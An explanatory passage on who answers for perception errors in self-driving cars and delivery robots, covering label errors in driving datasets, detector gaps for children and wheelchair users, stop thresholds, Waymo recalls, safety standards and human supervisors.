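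Raw agreement is also misleading for rare classes. Suppose two annotators sort pedestrians into children and adults, and each calls 3% of them children. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree 94% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

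If the two annotators agree on 98% of pedestrians, their kappa is only about 0.66. For *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two people label pedestrians by age in this way and reported very good kappas, between 0.83 and 0.93.

Some omissions come from rules applied after annotation. The nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. An annotator could have spotted a half-hidden child in the camera image and drawn the box correctly, and the team would still have deleted the box if it contained no points.

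### How many labels are wrong

The answer depends on what counts as wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* continued the KITTI work with three more datasets. Annotators went over each image repeatedly to mark anything that might belong to a class, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven people judged the class of each object. The researchers compared the result with the original labels. For the two driving datasets, the errors as a share of the original labels were:

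| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, only larger and clearer objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, only larger and clearer objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Many of the objects missing from KITTI's annotations are tiny, and some lie in regions that the original dataset marks as "don't care", so the 57.4% does not mean that the annotators carelessly overlooked a third of the objects on the street. The 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians similarly found that between 18% and 49% had no box or a badly fitting one, depending on how strictly it excluded pedestrians who were small, doubtful or deliberately ignored.

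Omissions affect a detector even when the labelling rules allow them. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 74.7 when tested against those labels and 26.7 against the fuller ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes typed prompts, improved from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms turned out to be real objects. The researchers suspect that the KITTI-trained detectors had adapted to the original labels, including their omissions. The low figures in the last column also matter to an investigator. If a robot fails to recognise someone because of its training labels, an unmarked person is a likelier explanation than a person with the wrong label.

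Other errors come from the labelling method. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined two public datasets and one of their own. Each box is supposed to show where an object was at one instant, but a rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed moves three metres in that time. The researchers suspect that annotators fitted the boxes to laser points without allowing for when the lidar recorded them. Some boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors affected benchmark scores by more than a new detection method typically improves on the previous best.

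On a pavement, the same mistake is small for a pedestrian, who covers about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A cyclist at five metres per second covers half a metre in that time, more than the thirty centimetres that the delivery robot leaves when it passes an obstacle. The annotator can't notice the mistake because the box fits the points on the screen. Comparing annotators' work wouldn't reveal it either, since a colleague with the same training would draw the same box. The engineers who specified the labelling tool knew how the lidar scans, or could have found out.

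Software can catch some errors without new labelling. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) wrote rules such as "an object keeps its class until it disappears" and "every box contains at least one lidar point" in a formal language that a program can check. Their program found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. But if annotators labelled a wheelchair user as a bollard in every frame, the labels would satisfy both rules.

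### Labels that a model proposes

Many developers now let a model draw the boxes and ask people only to confirm or correct them, which can save time. In the KITTI study, drawing a box by hand took 44 seconds on average, while eleven people together needed 38 seconds to answer whether a proposed box contained a pedestrian. But that single question was too crude and introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality checking could add more errors than it removed. Asking two simpler questions instead raised the total time to 57 seconds and gave better labels.

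The larger problem is that reviewers see only what the model proposes. In one comparison, the fuller labels contained 330 pedestrians whom the original annotators had missed or boxed badly. One detector proposed at most 186 of them for review and another at most 260, and under looser conditions as many as 66% of the errors never reached reviewers. The 2026 study tested several methods for finding label errors automatically. The simplest method, which ranked unexplained detections by confidence score, worked best. At its most balanced setting it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, and most of its alerts for Cityscapes were false. More elaborate methods had performed well in earlier tests, in which researchers planted artificial errors.

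People also tend to accept a class suggested to them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compared answers with and without a suggestion and found that suggesting a class raised support for it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, 6.1 points in Cityscapes and not at all in KITTI. The bias may therefore be small for clearly visible road users, but it is more of a worry in the doubtful cases that a human reviewer is there to settle.

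The manufacturer decides which model proposes the labels and how much of its output people review. Suppose the delivery robot's labelling model leaves a wheelchair user unmarked in one of every 200 pictures. A reviewer who examines 100 random pictures in full has a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of seeing no such case. A reviewer who examines only a random sample of the boxes the model drew will never see one, because the unmarked wheelchair users have no boxes. The manufacturer could then truthfully report that people checked the labels, and the reviewer would have done nothing wrong.

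### What an annotator can answer for

Manufacturers often buy their labels from another company. Scale AI annotated nuScenes with several rounds of what Fong and colleagues call "undocumented quality assurance", and they add that such suppliers generally don't disclose how they check their work. The nuScenes team therefore checked the labels itself, reviewing the size and class of every tracked object and the position of every box. It also looked up objects of unusual size and found several missing annotations by watching videos of each scene. A client that skips this step can't later explain how its labels were checked, because only the supplier's staff know.

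The annotator is the easiest person to connect to a particular label. Suppose the delivery robot's annotator followed the old guide and left the woman in the wheelchair unmarked. There is a case for holding him to account, because he could see that she was a person and may be the only one who ever looked at that picture. If the labelling tool had a button for reporting doubtful cases, pressing it would have taken him a few seconds.

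But he had no power to change the guide, and if he had marked her anyway, a reviewer would have recorded an error. He probably didn't know that the robot would pass an unmarked object at thirty centimetres. He also couldn't see from one picture that the instruction was removing wheelchair users from the whole dataset. An engineer could have found that out with a search. Where eleven people answer each question, one person who disagrees changes the result by one eleventh.

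Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue more generally that annotators and similar workers need protection from liability for failures they cannot prevent. Such workers keep correcting a system's faults but have no authority to fix the system, and when they report an error, the company treats the report as more training data rather than as a professional judgement. Medsker and Virmani draw on *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's study of the hidden human labour behind supposedly automatic services. Their essay is about AI agents and contains no new fieldwork on driving data. It makes a good case for the principle, but finding out whether a particular supplier listens to its annotators still requires asking the annotators.

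The principle doesn't excuse an annotator who clicks through pictures without looking. He has broken the one duty that was fully his, and his employer can fairly ask him to explain. If he reported the wheelchair problem and his team leader never passed it on, the team leader has to answer for that. Whoever approved the instruction is responsible for it. An annotator who followed a clear instruction in good faith, with no better information, has to answer only for having done the job as described.

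### Which people detectors miss

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors from research on 8,311 street images. In the final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night, they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, although the images contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

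The results for skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), named the shortage of darker-skinned people in training data as a major cause. In the final version, the detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned and 30.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians, a difference that was not significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. Both versions used the same number of skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors.

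Skin tone can matter. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite an earlier study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. In the press release, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, is "quite sure" that commercial systems have the same problems, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. This is an inference, since Zhang also says that manufacturers don't publish the details. Only a manufacturer can settle the question for its own robot, by measuring it.

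Who can close a detection gap depends on its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the image, and they show that undetected pedestrians in general tend to have small bounding boxes. If size is the whole explanation, buying more pictures of children may help less than fitting a sharper camera or driving more slowly, which are decisions for other departments. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall would help test this explanation.

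Khoshkdahan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that scarce data explains everything. They ran eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who had parallel legs or straight arms, or who were seen from the side, as people crossing in front of the car often are. Three quarters of the pedestrians in these pictures had straight arms, so the more common posture was the harder one to detect. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than hidden faces did. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle, and about 4 points higher for people with a hidden nose. A parked car hides the legs first, which makes a child half-hidden behind one harder to detect.

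Detectors also differed widely. At that threshold, the best one missed 8% of all pedestrians and the one with the ankle problem missed 44%. The team that chooses the detector can therefore affect children's safety as much as the team that buys the pictures.

Much less is known about how often detection systems miss wheelchair users. Researchers can compute a miss rate for a group only if annotators have marked who belongs to it. A manufacturer that relies on the common driving datasets will find no evidence that its system misses wheelchair users more often than other people, because nobody has labeled the wheelchair users in them.

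Newer models can also treat people unequally after detecting them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested how models that process both images and text decide whether a car should yield to a pedestrian. One of them, Qwen-2.5-VL, yielded to 7% of pedestrians with "fair white" skin, 6% with "brown" skin and none with "dark" skin. Other models favoured particular ethnic groups, such as pedestrians described as Indian. The tests used general-purpose models, not cars on the road. A developer who checked only whether the boxes and labels in the training examples were correct would not find this problem.

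### Tracing who accepted a gap

The delivery robot's manufacturer has now rewritten its guide and trained the software on the new class list. It tests the result on 20,000 labelled objects from pavements:

| Class | Objects | Correctly labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97% |
| Person using a mobility aid | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Child or animal | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Fixed obstacle | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
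| All | 20,000 | 19,405 | 97.0% |

The overall figure is almost useless for judging how the robot treats wheelchair users. It would have been 96.9% if the software had labelled none of the 50 correctly, and 97.2% if it had labelled them all correctly. Averaging the four classes with equal weight gives 81%, which at least suggests that something is wrong. The 40% is also uncertain. With 20 successes in 50 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, and the range is wider if the 50 boxes show the same four people repeatedly.

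If the robot later hits someone in a wheelchair, an investigator who wants to know who accepted the 40% needs several kinds of record. A datasheet, which describes a dataset's purpose, the sources of its recordings, who labelled them and what it contains, would show how few examples of mobility aids there were. The labelling guide's change history would show who replaced "anyone on foot" and when. The dataset's version records would show whether anyone then relabelled the older pictures. If nobody did, the training data still included examples that taught the software to treat wheelchair users as background, alongside new ones that taught it the opposite.

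None of these documents includes the name of the person who accepted the result. For that, the investigator needs the release approval, with the software version, the results for each class, the signer's name and the reason for going ahead. An approval might read: "Mobility aids 40%, accepted for the trial because the robot stops for anything within a metre." Even if the reason is a bad one, the investigator can ask the signer about it.

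nuScenes shows how far public records can go. Its makers published the class list, the annotation instructions and the cut-off for rare classes, so an outsider can reconstruct why the benchmark ignores wheelchairs. The same outsider can't reconstruct Scale AI's quality checks. Counts in a datasheet have a further weakness, which is that they cover only what annotators marked. The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes are not a count of the wheelchairs that the cars drove past, and nobody can learn from the datasheet how many the annotators overlooked.

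A signature doesn't prove that the signatory understood the figures. If the form listed all four classes, the head of safety had the 40% in front of her and has to explain why she accepted it. If the form gave only the 97%, the investigator should also ask who prepared it and why the head of safety signed without asking for the rest.

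## Setting rules for acting on a label and testing the result

The delivery robot recognises only 40% of people with mobility aids, and the danger to the other 60% depends on what it does when it mislabels them. If the software labels a wheelchair user "person" or "unknown", the robot still stops or keeps its distance. It passes her at thirty centimetres only if the label is "fixed obstacle". All three labels are wrong, but one is more dangerous because of the rules that people at the manufacturer wrote for acting on each label.

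A robot can also do harm with a correct label, and an investigator who checks only the labels might find nothing wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, writing that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A few months earlier, Waymo had recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

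### Where to put the threshold

Engineers can also use the expected-cost rule for labels to choose between two actions, stopping and driving on. Let *p* be the probability that the thing ahead is a person, C_miss the cost of failing to stop for a person, and C_false the cost of stopping for nothing. Driving on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. The robot should therefore stop when

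*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which is the same as

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless stop. If the manufacturer judges a miss to be 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad each error is assumed to be relative to the other. The delivery robot's engineers had set the threshold at 0.60, which is right only if failing to stop for a person is two thirds as bad as stopping for nothing. They surely didn't believe that, and probably chose 0.60 because it gave the fewest errors in tests. But anyone can do this calculation after an accident, and the engineers would then have to explain the result.

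A threshold of 0.1% has a price. Suppose the robot passes 500 objects a day, and the manufacturer has people check 10,000 of them, about three weeks' worth:

| Score for person | Objects | People among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.001 to 0.10 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Below 0.001 | 4,800 | 1 |

With a needless stop as the unit of cost, three possible thresholds compare as follows:

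| Threshold | Needless stops | People the robot doesn't stop for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 81 | 81,100 |
| 0.10 | 240 | 21 | 21,240 |
| 0.001 | 2,220 | 1 | 3,220 |

The lowest threshold is by far the best on these costs, but the robot now stops needlessly 111 times a day instead of five. At ten seconds a stop, that is over 18 minutes a day. The delivery company will complain, and so may anyone stuck behind the robot on a narrow pavement. A needless stop is worse still for a car on a fast road, because a driver behind may run into it, so a ratio that suits the robot can't simply be copied to a car.

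C_miss is the average harm done when the robot fails to notice someone. Most of these people will step aside, a few will get a bruise, and occasionally someone will break a wrist. Anyone who proposes a value of 1,000 should be able to explain how they arrived at it.

The robot can also be given a third option, slowing to a crawl. Suppose that slowing needlessly costs a tenth as much as stopping needlessly, and that slowing reduces the average cost of a miss from 1,000 to 50. By the same kind of calculation, the robot should slow down once *p* exceeds about 0.01%, and stop only above about 1.8%. It would then pass many of the 2,000 doubtful objects in the table slowly instead of stopping for them.

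### When the score is not a probability

The formula requires a probability, but the robot has only a confidence score. Suppose the network's raw number for "obstacle" is 8 higher than its number for "person". The score for "person" is then about 0.03%, which is below the threshold, so the robot drives on. If tests show that the network is overconfident, a common correction is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant. With a constant of 1.6, the difference falls to 5 and the score for the same object rises to 0.7%, nearly seven times the threshold, so the robot stops.

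Nobody would have noticed this error with a threshold of 0.60, because both scores are far below it. With a threshold of 0.1%, the benefit depends entirely on very low scores being accurate. If one in 200 of the objects scored below 0.001 was a person, the robot would fail to stop for 24 people instead of one, and the manufacturer would still be paying for all the needless stops. To check those scores, someone has to look through thousands of pictures, nearly all of bins and bollards.

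The calculation can also fail because two teams' settings conflict. If the perception team has set the detector's minimum score at 0.30, a detection scored 0.01 never reaches the planner, so the planning team's lower threshold has no effect. Each team can document its own setting properly without anyone noticing the conflict.

A single odd reading could also trigger a stop. To avoid this, engineers often require several readings in a row or add a delay, such as the one second that Uber's software waited before emergency braking in Tempe. The delay is part of the rule, and the vehicle keeps moving during it. In one second, a robot at walking pace covers about 1.4 metres, and a car at 60 kilometres per hour covers nearly 17.

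### Acting while in doubt

Slowing down is the simplest response to uncertainty, and Waymo adopted it after its robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software reduces speed when a car detects that it may be in such a zone. This gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe, but it doesn't help if the car detects nothing unusual.

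The planner can also allow for more than one possible label. For the man tying his shoelace, the software can pass on both scores instead of labelling him an obstacle, and look for a path that would be acceptable either way, such as waiting for a moment or passing a metre away. Once he stands up, his class is clear. But twenty objects with two possible classes each give about a million combinations, so engineers have the software drop those below a probability threshold, which someone also has to set.

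A second sensor can also help. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one person in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If the robot stops whenever either sensor reports a person, it misses only one in 10,000. If the same robot stops only when both report a person, it makes fewer needless stops but misses about one person in 50. In practice, the sensors' errors are often related. At night, someone in dark clothes is hard for a camera to see and also reflects less laser light. Both sensors can miss a glass bus shelter because light and laser pulses go through it.

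### Rules about what other drivers are doing

When several cars ahead swerve at the same spot, a human driver assumes something is lying there, even without seeing it. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote such inferences as logical rules and added them to a neural network. If a group of vehicles changes lanes in one place and no junction explains it, the software infers an obstacle. If the car in front is waiting at a traffic light, or a stream of traffic is crossing, the software infers that the light is red. Two vehicles that do the same thing within 20 seconds can count as a group. When the network and the rules disagree, the software follows the rules.

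The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. With the rules always switched on, accuracy on traffic lights improved in all eight sets of recordings. It rose from 48% to 85% in one rainy set, and the smallest gain was from 35% to 41%. For stopped vehicles that blocked the road, the combined system scored 100% throughout, compared with 23% to 93% for the network alone. The 100% score is weak evidence of the system's accuracy, because every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained a group lane change, so a program that always reported an obstruction would also have scored 100%.

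A more selective version applies the rules only when the network's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold the researchers set. In four simulated towns, the network alone found between 42% and 79% of red lights, and the network and rules together found between 77% and 99%. The gain was smaller for animals on the road, which were absent from the network's training data. The network alone found none, and the combination found 29% in one town and 33% in another. Because animals were rare, the network was still 93% and 94% accurate in those towns without finding any, so accuracy barely reflects the improvement.

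A written rule is useful to anyone dividing accountability because it has an author, and an investigator can read it and ask why it is there. It can still be a bad rule. Kimbrell and colleagues report that the logic on its own was around 95% accurate but dropped as low as 70%, and it can infer nothing on an empty road. It also relies on other drivers behaving correctly. In one of their examples, a driver sees a group of vehicles ahead fail to stop for what looks like a stop sign and concludes that it probably isn't one. A car with that rule would also ignore a real stop sign on a street where most drivers ignore it.

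### Keeping the robot out of trouble

A company that cannot quickly make its robot handle a situation can narrow the operating limits so that the robot seldom meets it. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already applied the restrictions. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

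The restrictions soon failed. Waymo decided when to restrict its cars partly from National Weather Service flash flood advisories, but on 20 May heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the service had sent one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times in one ride. By her account, the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. If so, it may not have detected the water at all, which would be a different failure from the one in San Antonio. Waymo then suspended its service in six cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

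Applying an operating limit that depends on the weather also requires a classification. A person or software must use forecasts and alerts to decide whether a particular road is at "high risk of flooding" at a particular hour, and that decision can be wrong. Some floods are not caused by weather. The Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst water main and got no answer.

Stopping causes problems too. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several robotaxis caused traffic jams in the city because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service there. For the delivery robot, "no snow" is an easy limit to apply in the morning, but someone should also decide what the robot does if snow starts to fall when it is two kilometres from the depot.

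Waymo's incidents in construction zones show that problems can recur after a company widens a robot's operating limits again. After thirteen incidents in April and May, Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. According to the report on that recall, the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software addressed both possible causes. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. A further recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, again removed freeways from the operating limits.

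On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo could previously resume once it was satisfied with its own fix, but now the department must be satisfied too.

### Counting the errors that matter

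An ordinary test of a detector counts every missed car, including misses that are usually harmless, such as failing to detect a parked car 80 metres away in a side street or the car ahead for a tenth of a second. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose counting only errors that could lead to a crash. Their method is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

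They begin with a driving situation in which a particular action would cause a crash, and work out which sequences of perception errors would make the car take that action. They call the combination a hazardous misperception pattern. Its contribution to the risk is

probability of the situation × probability of the error sequence in that situation × probability that a crash follows

The total for all patterns must stay within a "risk budget" for the perception system, which engineers can divide among the patterns. They also need an allowance for crashes that fit none of the patterns. For this, the researchers suggest starting from a catalogue of situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. Those crashes involved human drivers, though, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

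In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A lidar detector checks for the stopped car ten times a second, and the tracking software retains it until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The researchers used physics and simulation to find that losing the stopped car for 0.48 seconds (about five readings) at the worst moment would interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. So a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed readings, out of at most 55 during the approach.

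They then tested a real detector on recordings from KITTI:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Readings tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate after adding a 99% margin for chance | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 readings | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The chance of a hazardous sequence, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is at most about one in 10,000 approaches. The researchers assume a junction every 500 metres and a stopped car at each one, so this would allow one crash every 5,000 kilometres. That rate is too high to justify putting such a car on the road, but the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and the example covers only one pattern.

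The table is more useful for deciding what to do next. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost nine tenths of the calculated risk because the researchers had only 67 crowded readings and had to add a large margin. If they had tested as many crowded readings as uncrowded ones and found the same miss rate, the calculated risk would have fallen by almost nine tenths. This gives a manager reason to spend money on test data before a better detector.

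The weak point is the assumption that each miss is independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one particular car in every 1,000, perhaps because of an odd trailer. The risk is then at least one in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit, however good the detector is with ordinary cars. Similarly, if the delivery robot fails to recognise a particular user's wheelchair in one reading, looking again ten times a second will do little good.

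### Requirements that a system can fail

Someone has to define success before testing. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a formal language for checking labels that also works on a perception system's output. One of their example rules requires the system to assign a class to every new object within one second and keep it until the object disappears. They found a cyclist in the KITTI dataset whose label changed to "pedestrian" after two frames, which breaks the rule. Engineers can relax a rule that is too strict, for instance by requiring a correct class in only four frames out of five.

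Both numbers are judgements about safety. A car at 40 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres in the one second that an object may go unclassified. Writing the numbers down lets someone object to them before the robot is on the road.

Exact requirements also help when a carmaker buys its perception software from a supplier. The contract can specify whether the software must classify everything within range of the lidar or only objects above a certain size in the image. If it doesn't, and the software misses a distant child, each company can say the other was responsible.

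A test can combine fixed requirements with estimates of risk. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a procedure in which a system that breaks a fixed requirement fails immediately. If it meets them all, the testers compare the likelihood and severity of its remaining failures with what counts as tolerable. This order prevents a manufacturer from using good average performance to offset a clear breach.

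### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the delivery robot meets *n* people and stops for all of them. If its true failure rate is *q* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*) to the power of *n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

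To show a failure rate below one in a million, the manufacturer needs about three million encounters without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A fleet of 50 robots that each meet 150 people a day would reach three million in 400 days. But if each robot meets one wheelchair user a day, the fleet would need 164 years to show the same for wheelchair users. The manufacturer will have to accept a weaker claim for them, stage encounters on a test track, or make the robot so careful around anything it doesn't recognise that the claim matters less.

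The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count, although engineers can argue that most of the evidence still applies after a small change. Evidence from one set of conditions also doesn't automatically apply to others. By the time of the flood recall, Waymo's cars had driven 170 million miles without a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The company calculated from these miles that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Millions of miles on dry roads can support that claim without showing how a car will behave when it reaches a flooded one.

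Simulation can produce millions of encounters overnight, but only the kinds its programmers thought to include. The simulated people may also be easier or harder for the robot to recognise than real ones.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as a network misclassifying a person. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the learned component, manage its datasets from planning to retirement, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

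None of these standards requires an error-free system. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, ISO 21448 and the more general IEC 61508 require risk acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is unreasonable. The risk that remains after all precautions must be below that level. The standards don't set this level, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving performance as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the system's operating limits. This matters because a robotaxi that drives only in good weather on familiar streets should have fewer crashes than human drivers, who also drive in fog and on roads they don't know.

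On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and dealing with risks. Auditors examine these procedures for the system's whole life cycle, and manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). Testing takes place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

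*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft didn't set a single performance figure. There is a good case for this, since a figure suitable for a lorry on a motorway would make little sense for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian zone. But it leaves the manufacturer to propose the standard by which others will judge it, so the auditors need enough expertise to challenge the proposal. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. Whether compliance helps a manufacturer in court is a separate matter.

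### Who accepts the errors that remain

Waymo's recall reports show part of how one company makes such decisions. A Field Safety Committee reviewed the construction-zone incidents and restricted freeway driving. The Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, requested more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. An investigator can establish from this which body knew what, and when. But the reports name no individuals, and they cover decisions made after something had gone wrong. They don't include the earlier decision that slowing down was a good enough response to floodwater. That decision may be in the company's internal records, or nobody may have made it, if nobody had considered a flood too deep to cross on a fast road.

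The delivery robot's manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty if its release approval covers the rules for acting on labels as well as the test results. The figures need to be in a form the signer can picture, because "one missed person per 10,000 objects" sounds negligible. At that rate, 50 robots that each pass 500 objects a day would fail to stop for two or three people every day. Because the manufacturer saw only one such case in its 10,000 objects, the true number could be as high as twelve a day.

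A usable statement accepting the risk might read: "We treat failing to stop for a person as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop. We expect the fleet to fail to stop for two or three people a day, possibly as many as twelve, and nearly all of them will be able to step aside. We don't know the figure for wheelchair users. Until we do, the robots will stay off pavements less than two metres wide."

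A manager editing the draft is most likely to cut the third sentence, because it is an admission of ignorance. That ignorance is also the reason for the restriction in the fourth sentence. Anyone who later proposes allowing the robots onto narrower pavements will first have to find out how often they fail to recognise wheelchair users, or sign a statement that they went ahead without knowing.

Whoever signs to accept the risk should be able to delay the release, pay for more testing or narrow the operating limits. An engineer who can do none of these can vouch for the figures but should not accept the risk. The delivery company should sign too if it chooses the routes, since a robot that rarely meets wheelchair users in one district may meet them often outside a hospital. The people on the pavement may get hurt but sign nothing, so the town council can act for them when it issues the permit,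 if the manufacturer shows it the same figures.

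## Giving a human supervisor a part in the decision

The delivery robot's manufacturer expects its fleet to fail to stop for two or three people a day. Having someone watch the robots and step in could reduce that number. A supervisor can prevent harm, but she can also end up as little more than someone to blame after an accident. Which happens depends largely on the task and tools the company gives her.

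### Three kinds of supervisor

During the first trials, an employee walks behind the delivery robot with a stop button. She has to notice when the robot is about to do something wrong and stop it in time. Test operators in prototype cars have the same task, and so do the owners of cars that steer and brake by themselves but need constant supervision. They may all get no signal that the software has made a mistake.

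After the trials, the robot works alone. If it detects something unknown and has no room to pass, it pulls over and calls the delivery company. A remote helper there looks at the camera picture and answers a question such as "Is this a person?" SAE International calls this remote assistance, which means giving a vehicle information or advice. The helper sees only what the software flags as doubtful, so if the software classifies a wheelchair user as a bollard with high confidence, the robot doesn't call the helper.

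The fleet manager watches a map with 50 robots on it. Each robot passes 500 objects a day, or 25,000 in all, so in an eight-hour shift she would have little more than a second for each object. That is too little time to check the robots' labels, but she can notice that most complaints come from one street and take the robots off it.

### What a supervisor needs

It is fair to hold a supervisor to account for an error only if she could have done something about it. That takes information, time, skill, authority and a control that works. For the delivery robot, the checklist looks like this:

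| Question | Employee with stop button | Remote helper | Fleet manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she tell that something was wrong? | Sees the street, but not the label | Sees one picture, if the software sends it | Sees complaints and alerts, but not objects |
| Did she have time to act? | A second or two | As long as the robot can safely wait | Hours or days |
| Had she learned how? | Must know which mistakes the robot tends to make | Needs practice with doubtful pictures | Must be able to read error statistics |
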